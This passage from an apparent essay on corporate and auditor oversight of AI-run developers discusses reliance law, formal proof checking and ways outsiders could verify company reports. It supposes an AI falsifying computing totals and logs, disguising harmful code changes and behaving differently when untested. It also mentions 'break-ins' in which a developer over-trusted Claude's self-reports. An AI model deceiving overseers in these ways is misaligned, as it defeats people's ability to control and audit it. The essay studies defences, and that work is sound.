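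The evidence on officials is also more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. They may have been more careful because they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm while wrongly accusing thousands of families of benefits fraud. Officials who trust an AI no more than they trust a human expert may also still trust it too much.

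Auditors can even be too sceptical of AI. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford and colleagues gave 170 auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their own firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The same distrust could help a developer controlled by its own AI. An auditor might dismiss a warning from her firm's software and accept the company's figures because a human executive had signed them, although an AI had produced those too.

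Comparable experiments with company directors are hard to find, but directors do use AI. Thompson Coburn's *Directors' Use of AI is Outpacing Governance* (2026) cites a survey of 104 directors of US public companies, 82% of whom had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months.

### Whether the law protects directors who trust AI

Under Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a director is "fully protected" when relying in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when a director relies on a report from anyone else, if the director reasonably believes the subject is within that person's expertise and the company chose that person with reasonable care.

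An AI system is not an officer, an employee or a committee, and the clause on experts refers to a "person". *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026) concludes that AI does not fit neatly into any of the categories. Its output might still count as a company record, but the law firm Goodwin argues in *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) that raw output does not naturally qualify, because it lies outside the controls that make company records reliable. Goodwin advises directors to test AI output and treat it as one input among several.

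A director who asked a chatbot whether the company's models were safe, and relied on the answer, might therefore have little protection. But at an AI-dominated developer, the AI could draft the safety report and the head of safety could sign it, so the board would have a report from an officer. OGC, a legal services firm, argues in an article on Mondaq that directors should rely on AI's work only through the people who use and validate it. The signed report would meet that condition, at least on paper. Mojica asks whether the law protects directors who rely on experts who themselves rely on AI. The answer is not clear from the statute.

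As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). Such a claim would probably be hard to win. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes a "daunting high hurdle" for shareholders who accuse directors of overseeing a company in bad faith.

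The law professor Pierluigi Matera explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a missed warning alone does not make directors liable, because they cannot consciously ignore a warning that their AI monitor never raised. They could be liable if they ignored signs that the monitor itself was failing, such as a fall in the number of alerts or a mismatch between the AI's output and what regulators or whistleblowers say. On this view, an unusually clean record can be a reason to investigate, as the colleague of Karnofsky's imagined executive was trying to tell him.

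Mojica calls on Delaware's lawmakers to set clear standards for relying on AI. Montagnani and Passador (2026) question the basis for courts' deference to boards, which is the assumption that a human judgment lies behind each decision. They say this is no longer obvious. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, notes that directors may seek expert support but must own their decisions.

Australian law protects a director who relies on advice only if the director has independently assessed it. According to Better Boards, the Chief Justice of New South Wales has found that the use of AI strains this and other protections for directors. Delaware could adopt the same requirement, which might stop directors from simply accepting an officer's signature. But directors can independently assess a claim made by an AI only if they have evidence that doesn't come from the AI.

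### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can accept an AI's results without trusting the AI if it writes its proofs in a form that a computer can check. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof system had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with proofs of this kind.

The checking program, Lean, requires the author to write every step in a formal language. A small core program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not, however honest or intelligent the author is. Readers can run the check on their own machines, so they don't have to take the author's word.

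People must still read the formal statement of the theorem and its definitions to make sure that the computer has checked what the paper claims. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so a mathematician who could never follow the whole proof may still be able to confirm what it proves.

Without such a proof, readers must work through the argument or take it on trust. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales then led a team that rewrote the whole proof so that programs similar to Lean could check it. They finished in 2014, and accepting the proof then hardly depended on trusting Hales or the referees.

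Physics calculations are harder to verify. A physicist can test an answer against simple cases with known results, or repeat the whole calculation. But repeating a long calculation can take an expert days, and an AI can produce new ones much faster, so people will probably leave most unchecked.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people become more likely to defer to an AI as its output gets harder to verify. This is bad for oversight because people rely on the AI most where they are least able to detect its errors or deception.

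### Which of a company's reports outsiders could check

No company report comes with evidence as strong as a Lean proof, but outsiders could check some reports against records that the developer's AI does not control.

| What the company reports | How an outsider could check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Ask the bank directly | What past payments were really for |
| Computing use | Compare it with the cloud supplier's records | What the machines were working on |
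| Logs | Compare them with fingerprints stored elsewhere | Entries that were false from the start |
| Code | Rebuild the software and compare it with what is running | A harmful change that looks like an ordinary mistake |
| A model's aims | Test its behaviour and study its internal workings | A model that behaves differently when nobody is testing it |

The fingerprints would cost the company little. A standard mathematical function turns a log of any length into a short string of characters, and changing even one entry produces a different string. If the company sent an auditor the string for each hour's log, the auditor could later detect any alteration without having seen the log at the time, and the strings would not reveal the company's secrets. But an AI that controlled the logging system could write false entries in the first place, so the log would also have to come from equipment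 that the AI could not alter.

Checking a few reports at random would work well against a lie that the AI has to keep telling. Suppose an AI hides the computing power it has diverted by falsifying the company's total every day. An outsider picks 5% of days at random and compares the company's figure with the supplier's. The chance that all the false totals escape over 90 days is

0.95^90 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. On average, the outsider would find a mismatch after 20 days. That is much quicker than waiting for a quarterly summary, and it requires looking at only one report in 20. It would not work as well for Google DeepMind, because its parent company would often be supplying both sets of figures.

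Nobody can check a model's aims in this way, because there is no second record of them. Lean can't check them either, because nobody knows how to define "this model wants what its developers intended" as precisely as a mathematician defines the terms of a theorem. Researchers can watch what a model does and ask it why, but after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

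The reports that overseers could check would still give indirect evidence about an AI's aims once it began to spread beyond its developer. Until then, the company's books and logs could be accurate, and an auditor who checked all of them would find nothing wrong.

An auditor could therefore give a firm opinion on the company's cash and computing use, but might have to say that she does not know what the model's aims are. A rule could require her to list every important claim she could not verify without relying on the developer or its AI. The company would have to show the list to its board, so that directors would not mistake a clean audit of the accounts for evidence that people were still in control.
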